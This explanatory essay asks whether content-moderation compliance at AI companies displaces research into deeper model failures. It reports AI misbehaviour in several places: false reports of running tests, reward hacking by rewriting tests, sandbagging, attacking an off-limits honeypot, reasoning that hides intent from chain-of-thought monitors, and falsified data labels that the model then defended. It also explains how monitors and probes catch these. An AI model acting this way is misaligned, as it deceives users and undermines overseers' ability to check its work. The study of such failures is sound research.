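# Does compliance-driven safety work at AI companies displace the investigation of deeper model failures?

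## What content duties require of AI companies, and what deeper failures are

AI companies that offer chatbots to the public train their models to refuse certain requests, screen conversations with software, pass the worrying ones to human reviewers and report a small number to parents or the police. The law requires some of this, and companies choose to do the rest. A content moderation duty is a legal requirement that a company prevent, filter, label or report certain outputs or uses of its model. Compliance work is what staff do to meet an outside requirement, or to show that they have met it.

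Besides moderating content, AI companies look for deeper model failures, which are faults in what a model has learned to pursue or conceal. Such a fault can exist even when every answer the model gives passes a content check. Finding one takes machine-learning skill, computing power and access to the model, all of which moderation also uses. Critics of content rules suspect that moderation crowds out this work. Defenders think the rules lead companies to pay for people and tools they would not otherwise have, and others think the effect depends on how legislators word the duty.

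### Law, lawsuits and company policy

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced new limits on what ChatGPT will tell users about weapons and past mass attacks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports that teenagers will no longer get practical information about weapons or security systems, even when the question looks harmless and the account shows no sign of violent intent. For users of every age, ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks and will not reconstruct one, including which weapons the attacker used and how they got them. It will also be able to end a chat in which someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if that happens several times.

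OpenAI presented all this as its own policy, but it was under heavy pressure at the time. In early September, teachers, students and a principal who had been present at a school massacre in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, sued the company in a federal court in California. They allege that OpenAI knew the chief suspect was planning the attack and chose not to warn the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) also reports an allegation that the company's global affairs team overruled staff who wanted to alert the police. OpenAI denies the claims. The province sued later that month, according to *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026). Outsiders can't tell how much the lawsuits influenced OpenAI's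 policy, but it would be odd if they had played no part.

A statute specifies in advance what a company must do, but a company that might be sued has to guess what a court will later find adequate. That uncertainty gives it a reason to do more than any statute requires and to keep good records of what it did.

Unlike the weapons rule, the handling of child sexual abuse material involves a legal duty. American law requires online services to report such material once they know of it, but not to search for it. OpenAI searches for it anyway. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes its automated detection and reporting, and OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced the release of a further detection tool in November 2026. So even where the law is firmest, the required reporting builds on a voluntary search, and the same staff may well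 handle both.

### From a written rule to a running system

A rule such as "no practical weapons information for teenagers" has no effect until someone turns it into software and procedures. OpenAI has described most of them for its teenage users in documents published since late 2025.

The work starts with a written policy, and someone has to decide whether "practical information about weapons" covers how to sharpen a hunting knife, how a door lock works, or how long a musket took to load. OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) that even experienced teams often struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules, which can lead to gaps, uneven enforcement or overly broad filters. It published six teen policies with that document, on graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous activities and challenges, romantic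 or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods and services. None was devoted to weapons, so the October rule probably required new drafting.

Staff or contractors then collect questions and answers and label each one as allowed or disallowed under the policy. They can use these examples to build a classifier, a model that sorts text or behaviour into categories. A conventional classifier learns the boundary from the labelled examples, often thousands of them, and engineers must retrain it when the policy changes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a safety model that anyone can download, instead takes the written policy as a prompt and reasons about whether a given text falls under it. Developers can therefore change how it classifies text by rewriting the policy, but they still need labelled examples to test whether the new wording sorts hard cases correctly.

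The chatbot also has to learn the rule. After a model has learned general patterns from a large body of text, the company rewards the kinds of answer it wants, a stage called post-training. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the model should refuse to give instructions, tactics or planning help for violence, but should still discuss violence for factual, historical or preventive reasons, leaving out operational detail. OpenAI sets stricter rules for teenagers. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with its September model, engineers built new under-18 rules into post-training, so that the model answers differently when the user is known or predicted to be a minor. They also measure how often the model refuses harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on safety but be useless.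 The weapons rule deliberately allows some of these refusals, so a teenager with an innocent question will sometimes get no answer.

Training is never fully reliable, so companies also run classifiers on the user's message (input classifiers) and the model's answer (output classifiers). OpenAI's classifiers check text, images and audio in real time. The company also uses blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Because a single message often looks innocent, OpenAI has added a layer that combines signals from several conversations. Deciding what counts as a signal is hard. The AI news site Bot Mutiny points out in *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) that OpenAI's October announcement doesn't define the "warning signs" that trigger stricter answers, and that the company says it is still working on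 how to recognise them.

The limits for teenagers work only if the system can tell who is a teenager. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals its model uses: the account's age, the times of day someone is active, patterns of use over time and the age the user has given. When the model is unsure, the account gets the teen version. The company's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics of a user's conversations and warns that a new prediction can move an adult's account into the teen version. The adult can then send a live selfie or, in some countries, a government document to Persona, an outside verification firm, which deletes it within seven days and passes on only age information. So one rule about weapons depends on a second classifier that predicts age, plus a contractor, a privacy policy and an appeals route. Common Sense Media, an American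 nonprofit that had helped OpenAI with its teen policies, says it is unknown how well the company detects teenagers who are logged out or gave a false age.

When the automated systems flag a conversation or an account, trained reviewers read it in context. They may dismiss the flag, find a policy breach, or escalate the case. A ban can extend to the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal. In the most serious cases, investigators assess the risk against structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts, and notify the police if they find an imminent and credible danger to others. OpenAI says it made more than 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI gave no breakdown by outcome and no figure for an earlier quarter, so the number doesn't show whether the system is catching more real threats or just reporting more people. OpenAI's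 *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) announced a further measure, in place since July, under which parents get a notice if OpenAI deactivates a linked teen account for breaking its rules on violence.

The last item is the audit file, a record that lets others check what the company did. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, with updates every six months. It has also begun to publish test results on teen safety, as it announced in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The tests in the Astra card cover six areas and use examples from some of the hardest real conversations. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six. The company decides what goes into the file when a rule is voluntary, but under a legal duty a regulator could decide at least part of it and punish omissions. This is one reason mandated moderation may require more documentation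 than voluntary moderation of the same content.

Many of the people who work in this chain are lawyers, policy writers, reviewers and specialists in adolescent psychology, who would never have studied a model's inner workings. Moderation and deeper investigation overlap in the middle of the chain, in post-training, classifier building and test design. If moderation takes anything away from deeper investigation, it is most likely engineers' time and computing power at these stages.

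### What deeper model failures are

Deception, in the sense that matters for AI safety, is model behaviour that leads developers or users to a false belief and serves an aim the model was given or acquired in training. An honest mistake, such as a chatbot getting the date of a battle wrong, does not count. But if training rewarded reports of finished work and a coding assistant therefore claims to have run tests it never ran, that is deception, whether or not anything like a human intention lies behind the claim. OpenAI treats such cases as serious because a model that misrepresents its work is harder to supervise, and because the habit may point to a broader tendency to put finishing the task above safety.

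A hidden objective is an unintended aim that a model picks up in training and that its ordinary answers do not reveal. It is hard to find because it can lead to the same behavior as the intended aim in nearly all cases. For example, a model trained to please its graders would answer most questions the same way as a model trained to be helpful.

A model sandbags when it deliberately underperforms on a test. Companies decide how strong a model's safeguards need to be by measuring what it can do, so a model that hides an ability in testing could reach the public with safeguards meant for a weaker one.

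The remaining failure, reward hacking, arises from how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a program scores each of the model's attempts, and training reinforces the behavior that scores well. Suppose the program checks only whether software passes its tests. A model can raise its score by fixing the software or by rewriting the tests, and the program may reward both equally. If the model rewrites the tests and then tells the user that the software works, it is also deceiving the user.

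### How investigators look for them

The most direct method is a behavioural test, in which investigators put the model in a situation where the fault would show and count how often it does. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model gets a task that calls for a web search, but the search tool is broken, and graders check whether the final message mentions the failure. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as Astra when both ran at their highest reasoning setting. On coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports, Sol's rate of false reports was four times Astra's.

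To test for cheating, OpenAI used very difficult hacking exercises in which a model must break into a designated target and retrieve a hidden string of text, the "flag". As a planted temptation, or honeypot, the testers placed a second copy of the flag in a part of the surrounding test system that was easier to break into but that the model was not supposed to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4 percent of attempts. Astra never did, and it solved the real problem 1.3 percent of the time. OpenAI cautions that a score of zero on two honeypot services is limited evidence about other tasks, which seems right.

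A model that recognises it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, may behave well for that reason alone. This weakness in behavioural tests gets worse as models improve. When OpenAI replayed about 54,000 real coding tasks from its own staff, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 percent of them, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. These figures include only cases in which the model put the thought into words.

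Those words come from the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Reading it is the second main method, and because there is far too much for people to read, investigators use another model, called the monitor. They test the monitor on cases where they already know the truth. For example, they might add a hint to a question, confirm that it changes the model's answers, and then check whether the monitor can detect the hint's influence in the reasoning. Chains of thought are especially useful for detecting sandbagging, since a deliberately wrong answer can't be distinguished from an honest mistake by the answer alone. But a model can leave things out of its reasoning. OpenAI found Astra's chains of thought less revealing than Sol's, and the newsletter Transformer quoted the system card's statement that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely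 be unable to catch it".

Activation probes do without the model's words. As a model processes text, its internal layers produce long lists of numbers, known as activations. Researchers record the activations while the model handles examples that people have labelled honest or deceptive, and then fit a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. In its simplest form the probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

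where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights learned from the labelled examples, b is a constant, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result p is an estimate of how likely it is that the model is being deceptive at that moment. The mathematics is easy, and the labels are the difficulty. If the deceptive examples all come from a model told to play a liar, the probe may have learned to detect play-acting. OpenAI names activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating now that chains of thought are giving it less to go on.

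Nobody has a collection of naturally occurring hidden objectives with known answers, so researchers test for them indirectly, by creating their own. One team deliberately trains a fault into a model, such as a secret preference that the model also learns to deny. A second team, which doesn't know what the fault is, has a limited time to find it by any method, including interviews, probes and searches of the training data. Because the first team knows the answer, it can fairly score both the methods and the people using them. Unlike a honeypot, which plants a temptation in the environment and leaves the model unchanged, this kind of audit alters the model. It is uncertain how far success carries over to real faults, because a fault trained in over a few days may be cruder and easier to find than one that developed over months of ordinary training.

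### Clean outputs from a deceptive model

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for strategic deception, examined a near-final version of Astra before its release. In one simulation, the model helped with research on the welfare of AI models, which included labelling data. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claim to a human or withheld a correction.

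A moderation system would not flag those outputs. A data label contains no weapons advice, gore or sexual content, and it would pass a filter for thirteen-year-olds. The label is false because it does not match the data it describes, and a content classifier that compares text with a written policy would not check for that. Reviewers would therefore never see the conversation.

Apollo ran a control that bears on whether the false labels were mere carelessness. Its prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm welfare further down the line. At the earlier rate, about 34 of the 20,000 control runs should have contained false labels, but none did. This is consistent with the model's labelling having depended on the consequences it expected. The result doesn't rule out carelessness, since a prompt that stresses the harm from errors might also make a careless model more careful, but the repeated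 claims and withheld corrections are also evidence against it. It remains unclear exactly what aim the falsification served.

Apollo had three days for testing, and Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1 percent of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the highest. Apollo does not consider low rates of misbehaviour under those conditions substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment. The 0.17 percent rate is therefore a poor guide to how often Astra would do this in ordinary use, but it is enough to establish that a model can do it without producing any disallowed sentences.

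### Capacity and capability

Whether compliance displaces deeper investigation depends on two things. The first is capacity, or whether moderation duties use up the staff, computing power, money and management attention that a company can spend on safety. The second is capability, or whether moderation work makes the company better or worse at detecting deception. Compliance can reduce one while increasing the other. A company might move ten engineers from deception research to a teen-safety classifier, and find two years later that the monitoring system they built is just what the deception researchers needed. Or a new law might lead a company to fund a larger safety department, whose training methods teach the model to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning and so make deception harder to detect.

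Compliance work displaces deeper investigation if a company would have done more of that investigation without it. The size of the displacement is the difference between what the company would have done and what it did, and only the latter can be observed. Suppose a company has 20 people studying deception when a content law passes, and 15 two years later. If it would have cut the team to 12 without the law, to put more people on products, the law may have saved three posts. Displacement can also occur while a team grows from 20 to 25, if it would have reached 40 without the compliance work. A busy moderation department or a researcher's complaint about paperwork is therefore little evidence of displacement without some estimate of how much investigation the company would otherwise have done.

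The estimate also depends on what one assumes would happen without regulation. If every content law were repealed, OpenAI would still face the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, anxious parents and pressure to protect its reputation, and it would probably still have a rule about teenagers and weapons. The hours its engineers spend on that rule use up safety capacity, but they can't be attributed to regulation. By the same reasoning, a law that requires a company to do what it already does would displace little beyond the time it takes to prove compliance.

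## The case that compliance work pushes out deeper investigation

Much of the support for the view that content duties crowd out deeper investigation comes from researchers who have studied safety paperwork in construction and mining. They think proving compliance often takes a lot of time, and they argue that many safety activities achieve nothing. A separate argument from economics is that even useful work can drive out other useful work if only one of the two is easy to measure.

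### Safety clutter

In 2018 Drew Rae of Griffith University, with David Provan, David Weber and Sidney Dekker, coined the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents, roles and activities that are carried out in the name of safety but do not make operations safer. Their account is mainly theoretical. Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, in *Safety clutter*, describe it as explaining how clutter accumulates and persists, with little guidance on how to spot it in a particular activity. Lim, Lingard and colleagues (2025), in *Decluttering Safety*, group it with studies that consulted frontline workers or stayed inside a single organisation. Their account is therefore a better guide to how clutter arises than to how common it is. It was not about AI companies, so what follows about them is inference.

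*Safety clutter and what to do about it* (Provan, 2020), a talk for an Australian workplace safety regulator, describes a mining site where workers filled in a risk card before each job. The managers took the number of completed cards as proof that the system worked. When Provan and the managers went through a month's worth, about 8,000 cards, they found two that identified a hazard. The same worker had written both, on consecutive days, about the same broken machine. On the third day the machine was still broken, but the job could not wait, so the worker did it anyway and went back to ticking the boxes.

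Rae and colleagues trace clutter to duplication, generalisation and over-specification. Duplication means doing several similar activities that serve the same function. An employers' representative told Lim and colleagues that building firms had added a short hazard card because nobody read the work plans, which ran to 60 or 90 pages and already covered the same hazards. A contractor in the same study dealt with four or five external auditors a year, each with a different idea of what the safety system should contain, and kept rewriting the system to suit them. An AI company that sells one chatbot in many countries could similarly end up assessing the risks to teenagers separately for each regulator, for its own system card and for a court, with a slightly different definition of a harmful answer each time. Its engineers would have to rerun the tests for each report the lawyers wrote.

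Generalisation means applying a rule outside the setting it was made for. Provan described companies that required a permit for high-risk jobs, thought it worked, and extended it to every job. Workers then filled in five or ten times as many permits, became very efficient at it, and stopped thinking differently about the one job in five that was really dangerous. In a hypothetical AI example, a company might extend a release review designed for a public chatbot to its research models. A team studying deception may need a model deliberately trained to lie, or one without the usual refusals. If every model had to pass the same content checks, the team would wait for an approval that protects nobody, since the public will never use its model.

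Too much detail turns a simple precaution into a bureaucratic one. On The Safety of Work, a podcast on safety research, Provan recalled a 28-page instruction on how to spray weeds on a concrete path with a biodegradable weedkiller from the supermarket. The rule that teenagers should get no practical information about weapons could grow in the same way, since each borderline case that a reviewer settles can add a paragraph to the policy, a batch of labelled examples and a test to repeat with every new model. But a long content policy is weaker evidence of clutter than a long work instruction, because a classifier given a vague policy will enforce it unevenly, while a gardener can use common sense to interpret a vague instruction.

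Clutter persists because adding a safety activity is easier than removing one. Accidents and outside pressure regularly prompt companies to add activities, but companies rarely have occasion to ask whether an old one still does anything. Provan described a company that had installed live tracking in its vehicles but still made drivers file a written journey plan listing their route and rest stops. Anyone who proposes dropping such a form risks looking as if they don't care about safety, and colleagues worry about going to jail if an accident follows. Lingard's *What is safety clutter, really?* summarises research in which participants said that builders produce excessive documents as a defence against prosecution, though the participants thought this protection was largely illusory.

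The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits give OpenAI's managers a strong reason to think the same way. An executive who retired a violence filter because it caught nothing useful would have to imagine explaining that decision to a jury. Unlike building firms, AI companies also face pressure to loosen bad filters, because they measure how often their models refuse harmless requests and users complain about those refusals. That pressure doesn't apply to reports, logs or second reviews, so if clutter builds up at AI companies, it is probably in the records rather than the filters.

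Rae and colleagues name several harms of safety clutter. The most obvious is opportunity cost, the value of what people would otherwise have done with the time. Raheemy and colleagues make a similar point about preventing serious injuries, because planning and checking the controls on dangerous jobs competes with every other safety demand for limited attention. Clutter also makes people cynical, since those who see a lot of pointless safety work come to assume that all of it is pointless. And it encourages surface compliance, in which people meet the letter of a requirement without achieving its purpose. Provan described workers who filled in the whole week's risk cards on a Sunday afternoon, leaving only the date and time to add.

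Cynicism and surface compliance might hurt the search for deception more than lost hours do. Apollo Research caught Astra producing false data labels that were rare and looked like ordinary data. To find something like that, a person has to treat an odd result as a reason to keep looking. Someone who has spent a year closing tickets to meet a reporting deadline may have lost that habit, although this too is an inference from miners and builders.

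### Records in place of results

*Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) explains why managers may not notice if so much safety work is useless. It distinguishes "safety work", meaning activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, from "the safety of work", meaning the prevention of injury. Preventing injury is extremely difficult to measure or demonstrate, so managers rely instead on evidence that people did the safety work. The mine's managers did this when they answered a question about hazards with a count of cards.

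Rae and Provan divide safety work into four kinds. Social safety work affirms that the organisation values safety, demonstrated safety work proves safety to outsiders, administrative safety work sets and follows rules, and physical safety work changes the working environment. An AI company's nearest equivalents would be, in that order, a chief executive's public commitments, a transparency report, a content policy with its review procedure, and changes to the model or the software around it. The blog post *smoke screen safety* objects that the division leads readers to accept its inventors' assumptions about what safety is, and argues that safety is really about helping people tackle risk. The objection has some philosophical force, but one can use the categories to ask how staff spend their time without accepting them as a definition of safety.

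The scheme also shows that the clutter argument fits content duties badly, because whether a moderation system counts as clutter depends on the danger being considered. A filter that blocks weapons advice is physical safety work, since it changes what the chatbot does. The same filter does nothing about a hidden objective, and if the company cites it as evidence that the model is safe in general, it is only demonstrated safety work.

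*An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that safety professionals concentrate on social, demonstrated and administrative safety work. Physical safety work was organisationally difficult for them, they often couldn't state an objective for their tasks, and line managers' goals took priority over their advice. The same difficulty could arise at an AI company, where a safety employee can write a risk assessment without anyone's permission but needs extensive approval to retrain a model or delay a launch. If a new law brings in more safety staff without giving them more authority, much of their effort may go into documents.

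Outside inspection can make this worse. In *The Audit Society*, Power (1999) argues that audits impose their own values on the organisations they examine, often with unintended and harmful effects. LSE, where Power is a professor of accounting, traces the argument to governments' move from direct control towards regulators and self-control inside organisations. Inspectors who no longer supervise the work have to check the organisation's own system of control, which they can do only if that system produces something to check. Organisations therefore introduced numerical performance measures to make themselves auditable, and managers began to run the organisation by those measures. The public then takes the auditor's certificate to mean that the operation is sound, when it certifies only that the paperwork is in order.

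On the podcast, Rae described a site where staff created a hazard so that a manager coming to check the control of critical hazards would have something to inspect. *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?* (Provan and Rae, 2020) applies the question to Australian workplace inspectors, who put indirect pressure on frontline work by regulating management systems.

Content duties suit this kind of inspection well. A regulator can ask how many conversations a company flagged, how quickly reviewers read them and how many it referred to the police. There is no comparable count of hidden objectives, because nobody knows how many there are to find. People may then treat moderation figures as a measure of the whole model's safety. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) gives a close parallel from building sites, where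 companies treat the rate of recordable injuries as a reliable sign of the risk of serious ones, although the evidence does not support this. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that provide assurance even where it is unwarranted, and find it both in past accidents and in everyday safety work. Good moderation figures for Astra might well have reassured a board without revealing anything about the false labels.

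Some writers on AI have already taken up these ideas. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from disasters in other fields, warns that organisations can use documents as symbols of compliance without reducing risk. It recommends that teams use documentation to work through problems as they go, instead of filling it in afterwards to tick a box. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) discusses safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Companies that do them badly produce "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a conclusion already reached. The paper finds a similar worry in the alignment researcher Ryan Greenblatt's criticism that safety cases for advanced AI have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people reason worse.

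This criticism applies to deeper investigation as well as to moderation, because the tendency Power describes comes from having to satisfy an outside checker, whatever the subject of the check. If a legislature replaced its content rules with a requirement that companies document their search for deception, the companies could fill that file with tests they expected the model to pass.

*There is no such thing as an audit society* (Maltby, 2007) rejects Power's thesis outright. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2021) still finds that audit trails encourage more audit trails, but adds that auditing does not inherently destroy value and may create it. That seems especially plausible at AI companies, where an investigator who suspects deception needs logs of what the model did. The investigator could find a fault using records kept for a regulator, provided that they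 cover the relevant behavior and the investigator is allowed to read them.

### When only one kind of work is easy to measure

Compliance work could displace deeper investigation even if every filter and report does some good. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains how, beginning with a dispute over whether schools should pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to concentrate on the basic skills the tests measured and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, writing and speaking. Some teachers cheated, including one in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography students test answers to improve her own performance rating.

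The economists' general point is that a reward for one task also affects how people divide their attention among all their tasks. A simple version of their model makes this precise. A worker puts effort e1 into work that others can measure and effort e2 into work that they cannot. The worker gains b1 for each unit of measured work and b2 for each unit of unmeasured work. The cost of the effort to the worker is

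C = ½(e1² + e2²) + k·e1·e2

The squared terms make each additional unit of effort harder than the one before. The number k, which lies between −1 and 1, determines how the two kinds of work interact. If k is positive, doing more of one makes the other harder, as when both need the same hours. If k is negative, doing more of one makes the other easier, as when both use the same tool.

The worker chooses e1 and e2 to make total gains minus cost as large as possible. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that this happens when the reward for each task equals the cost of doing slightly more of it, so here

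b1 = e1 + k·e2

b2 = e2 + k·e1

Solving the first equation for e1 and putting the result into the second gives

e2 = (b2 − k·b1) / (1 − k²)

as long as the answer is not negative. If it is, the worker does no unmeasured work at all.

For an AI company, e1 is moderation work that a regulator can check and e2 is the investigation of deception. A new law with fines raises b1. The reward b2 need not be money. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers will teach some higher-order thinking without extra pay, and a researcher may likewise study deception out of curiosity, professional pride or worry. In the example below, b2 stays at 1 and the law raises b1 from 1 to 1.5. The values of k are illustrations, not estimates.

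| Interaction between the tasks | Moderation effort e1 | Deeper investigation e2 |
|---|---|---|
| They compete (k = 0.5) | rises from 0.67 to 1.33 | falls from 0.67 to 0.33 |
| They are independent (k = 0) | rises from 1.00 to 1.50 | stays at 1.00 |
| They help each other (k = −0.5) | rises from 2.00 to 2.67 | rises from 2.00 to 2.33 |

When the tasks compete, deeper investigation falls by half, even though the reward for it hasn't fallen. Total effort rises from 1.33 to 1.67, so the company could truthfully tell the public that it was working harder on safety than before. If the law raised b1 to 2, deeper investigation would stop altogether. When the tasks help each other, the same law produces more of both. The starting levels differ between the rows only because k also changes how demanding the work is overall, so the relevant comparison is the change within each row.

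Much of the disagreement about content duties is therefore about whether k is positive or negative. People who think moderation displaces deeper work are thinking of engineers and processors that can do only one thing at a time, while those who think it helps are thinking of classifiers, logs and monitoring systems that both kinds of work can use. Both could be right about different employees. For a lawyer who drafts content policies, k is probably close to zero, and for a post-training engineer with two deadlines it is probably positive. For someone building a system that reads long records of a model's actions, it could be negative, since the system might catch both a user planning an attack and a model faking its results. k could also change from positive to negative once such a system is finished.

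In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, when two tasks compete and nobody can measure the second, the only way to encourage it through pay is to weaken the reward for the first. They use this to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, because a builder chasing the bonus would skimp on care and good advice, which are harder to measure. The same reasoning would favour mild penalties for moderation failures at AI companies. Few legislators would accept mild penalties for failures involving child sexual abuse material, with good reason.

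Splitting the work is more practical. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis, an employer should give the most easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, and offer stronger incentives to the first. An AI company would do this by putting moderation in one department and deception research in another, so that no researcher felt pulled towards the measured work. But an executive still has to divide new positions and computing time between the departments. An executive who faces fines for failing at moderation but no penalty for neglecting deception will feel the same pull towards the measured work.

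### Weak points in the argument

Whether a safety activity is clutter depends partly on what staff believe about it. Provan suggests asking what the activity is meant to contribute, how anyone knows that it works, and whether everyone involved agrees about it. At one large organisation, Provan asked a safety team of about 150 people to rate about 25 of its activities by how much they reduced risk. More than half of the activities got a neutral rating. Provan took this to mean that much of the team disagreed that those activities worked, but a neutral rating could equally mean that people didn't know.

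People who call a precaution useless may not know whether it is, because someone who has never seen a rare accident can't easily tell a useless precaution from one that has been working. *Identifying safety practices perceived as low value* (Halligan, Janes and Conner, 2023) also relied on the perceptions of healthcare staff. An engineer at an AI company might regard a child-safety report as clutter because they see no result, while investigators elsewhere are using it to find a child. Even the 8,000 risk cards leave some doubt. If a card reminded a worker to look around and fix a loose cable, the worker might then tick every box truthfully and leave no record of the benefit. The broken machine makes that explanation harder to accept, but it is a single case.

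Raheemy and colleagues have tried to strengthen the idea with three expert focus groups and observation at 11 building sites. They treat clutter as waste within an activity as people carry it out, rather than as a label for the whole activity. The same risk card can then be waste when one crew fills it in on Sunday and valuable when another uses it to plan the job. This better definition would suit content moderation, where a review step might be useful for violent threats but useless for romantic roleplay. But they acknowledge that a direct causal link between clutter and serious injuries needs more evidence, and Lim and colleagues add that the consequences of removing supposed clutter remain untested. Without such tests, nobody can be sure that a company that dropped a report would use the time for anything better.

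The economic model has a different weakness. It holds b2, the value a company places on deeper investigation, fixed, but a new law might change that too. With k at 0.5 and b1 at 1.5, raising b2 from 1 to 1.25 returns deeper effort to its starting level of 0.67. A company could raise b2 by promoting people who find hidden faults, and a regulator could encourage this by asking about deception during a content inspection.

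But b2 could also fall. If executives took good moderation figures as proof that their model was safe in general, they might see less reason to look further. Suppose b2 fell to 0.75 as b1 rose to 1.5. With k at 0.5, deeper investigation would drop to zero. With k at −0.5, it would be 2.00, the same as before the law, because false assurance would have cancelled the benefit of the shared tools. The economic argument and the one about paperwork reinforce each other here, and together they make the strongest case for displacement. However, the size of any fall in b2 is unknown, so they show only that displacement could happen.

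The model also describes a single worker, whereas a company with a new legal duty can hire more people. Rae and Provan have doubts about safety work, but they think organisations may need it even when it prevents no injuries, because without it they could not convince outsiders that they were doing enough, and that would keep them from pursuing their main business. An AI company's main business also helps pay for the researchers who look for deception.

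## The case that duties add capacity, and the case that their wording decides

Defenders of content duties argue that when AI companies don't have to moderate anything, safety research competes mainly with product work and usually loses. The engineers who can build a classifier or search for a hidden objective can also make the next model faster or cheaper, which customers pay for. On this view, a legal duty gives safety staff a budget, colleagues, data and an executive who has to listen to them. Some scholars of regulation argue instead that the effect of a duty depends on how legislators write it.

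### How a duty could build a safety department

According to this argument, a company with a legal duty to filter or report risks a fine as well as bad publicity if it fails to do so. Executives therefore approve new positions for people to write the policy, build the classifier and answer the regulator. These staff need access to the model, logs of its conversations and computing time, which they can also use for work the law doesn't cover. For example, a system for catching violent users might also catch a model faking its results.

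The later steps are weaker than the earlier ones. A large fine will probably lead to hiring, but a company can meet a filtering duty with staff who see only the model's input and output text and have no reason to ask for access to its activations.

Research on older industries gives the argument some support. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, note that companies may not look for changes that would benefit both themselves and the public, because the search costs more than they expect to gain. If a law makes them search anyway, they may act on what they find. Massachusetts required firms that used large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but not to carry out the plans. About 80 percent of the facilities in one survey still reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. That figure is self-reported, and it includes facilities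 that completed only some of their projects.

Those firms could save money by using fewer chemicals. An AI company has a similar interest in catching a coding assistant that lies about its tests, because customers will eventually notice. It has less to gain commercially from finding a hidden objective that rarely affects an answer.

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, cite research that found reductions in toxic air pollution in states with planning laws, and in foodborne illness after food companies had to plan for hazards. Both improvements were in areas the laws covered. A content duty doesn't cover deception, so it would help against deception only if its benefits extended to areas outside the law, and these findings can't show that they would.

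### Compliance work done by AI

Compliance would compete less with research if it took up fewer hours. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, predict that AI systems will increasingly do this work cheaply and on their own. They expect models to test other models, compile the results into reports, watch for incidents, keep up with changes in the law and correspond with regulators. O'Keefe and Frazier lean towards opposite sides of the debate over regulating AI, but they agree that this "automated compliance" would ease the trade-off between safety rules and innovation.

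Their list also includes automated interpretability, in which one model helps people understand how another makes decisions. If a law required this, some compliance work would also be deeper investigation.

Some compliance burdens would remain even with automation. Software can't guard a data centre, and some tests are designed to need people. If a law made companies wait six months before releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), automation would not shorten the wait.

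The prediction also helps only if the tools exist before the duties take effect. O'Keefe and Frazier therefore propose an "automatability trigger", a clause that keeps a law from taking effect until software can handle most of the compliance. Their example is a law against exporting models that would substantially help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. It would take effect one month after the US commerce secretary found that an automated tool could identify the models the law covered. The tool would have to wrongly include at most 1 percent of models, miss at most 1 percent, cost at most $10,000 per model, be available to every affected firm on fair terms and produce a summary that people could check. The numbers are placeholders. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that such a trigger could make a law take effect too late if dangerous abilities appear before the tools do.

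They also suggest that regulators could treat the use of an approved tool as evidence of compliance, under several conditions. Companies would have to give the tool complete information and not manipulate it. Regulators would need confidence that its approval meant the model would be safe in use. Ideally, several vendors would compete, since a single vendor could charge enough to cancel the savings.

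These conditions look achievable for much content moderation, where people can check a sample of the tool's decisions against a written policy. They are much harder to meet for deception. Nobody could confirm that a tool misses only 1 percent of hidden objectives, since researchers planted the only known examples. The model doing the checking might also have the fault it is supposed to find. Even if automation freed half the compliance staff, executives could move them to product work.

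### How much safety rules cost

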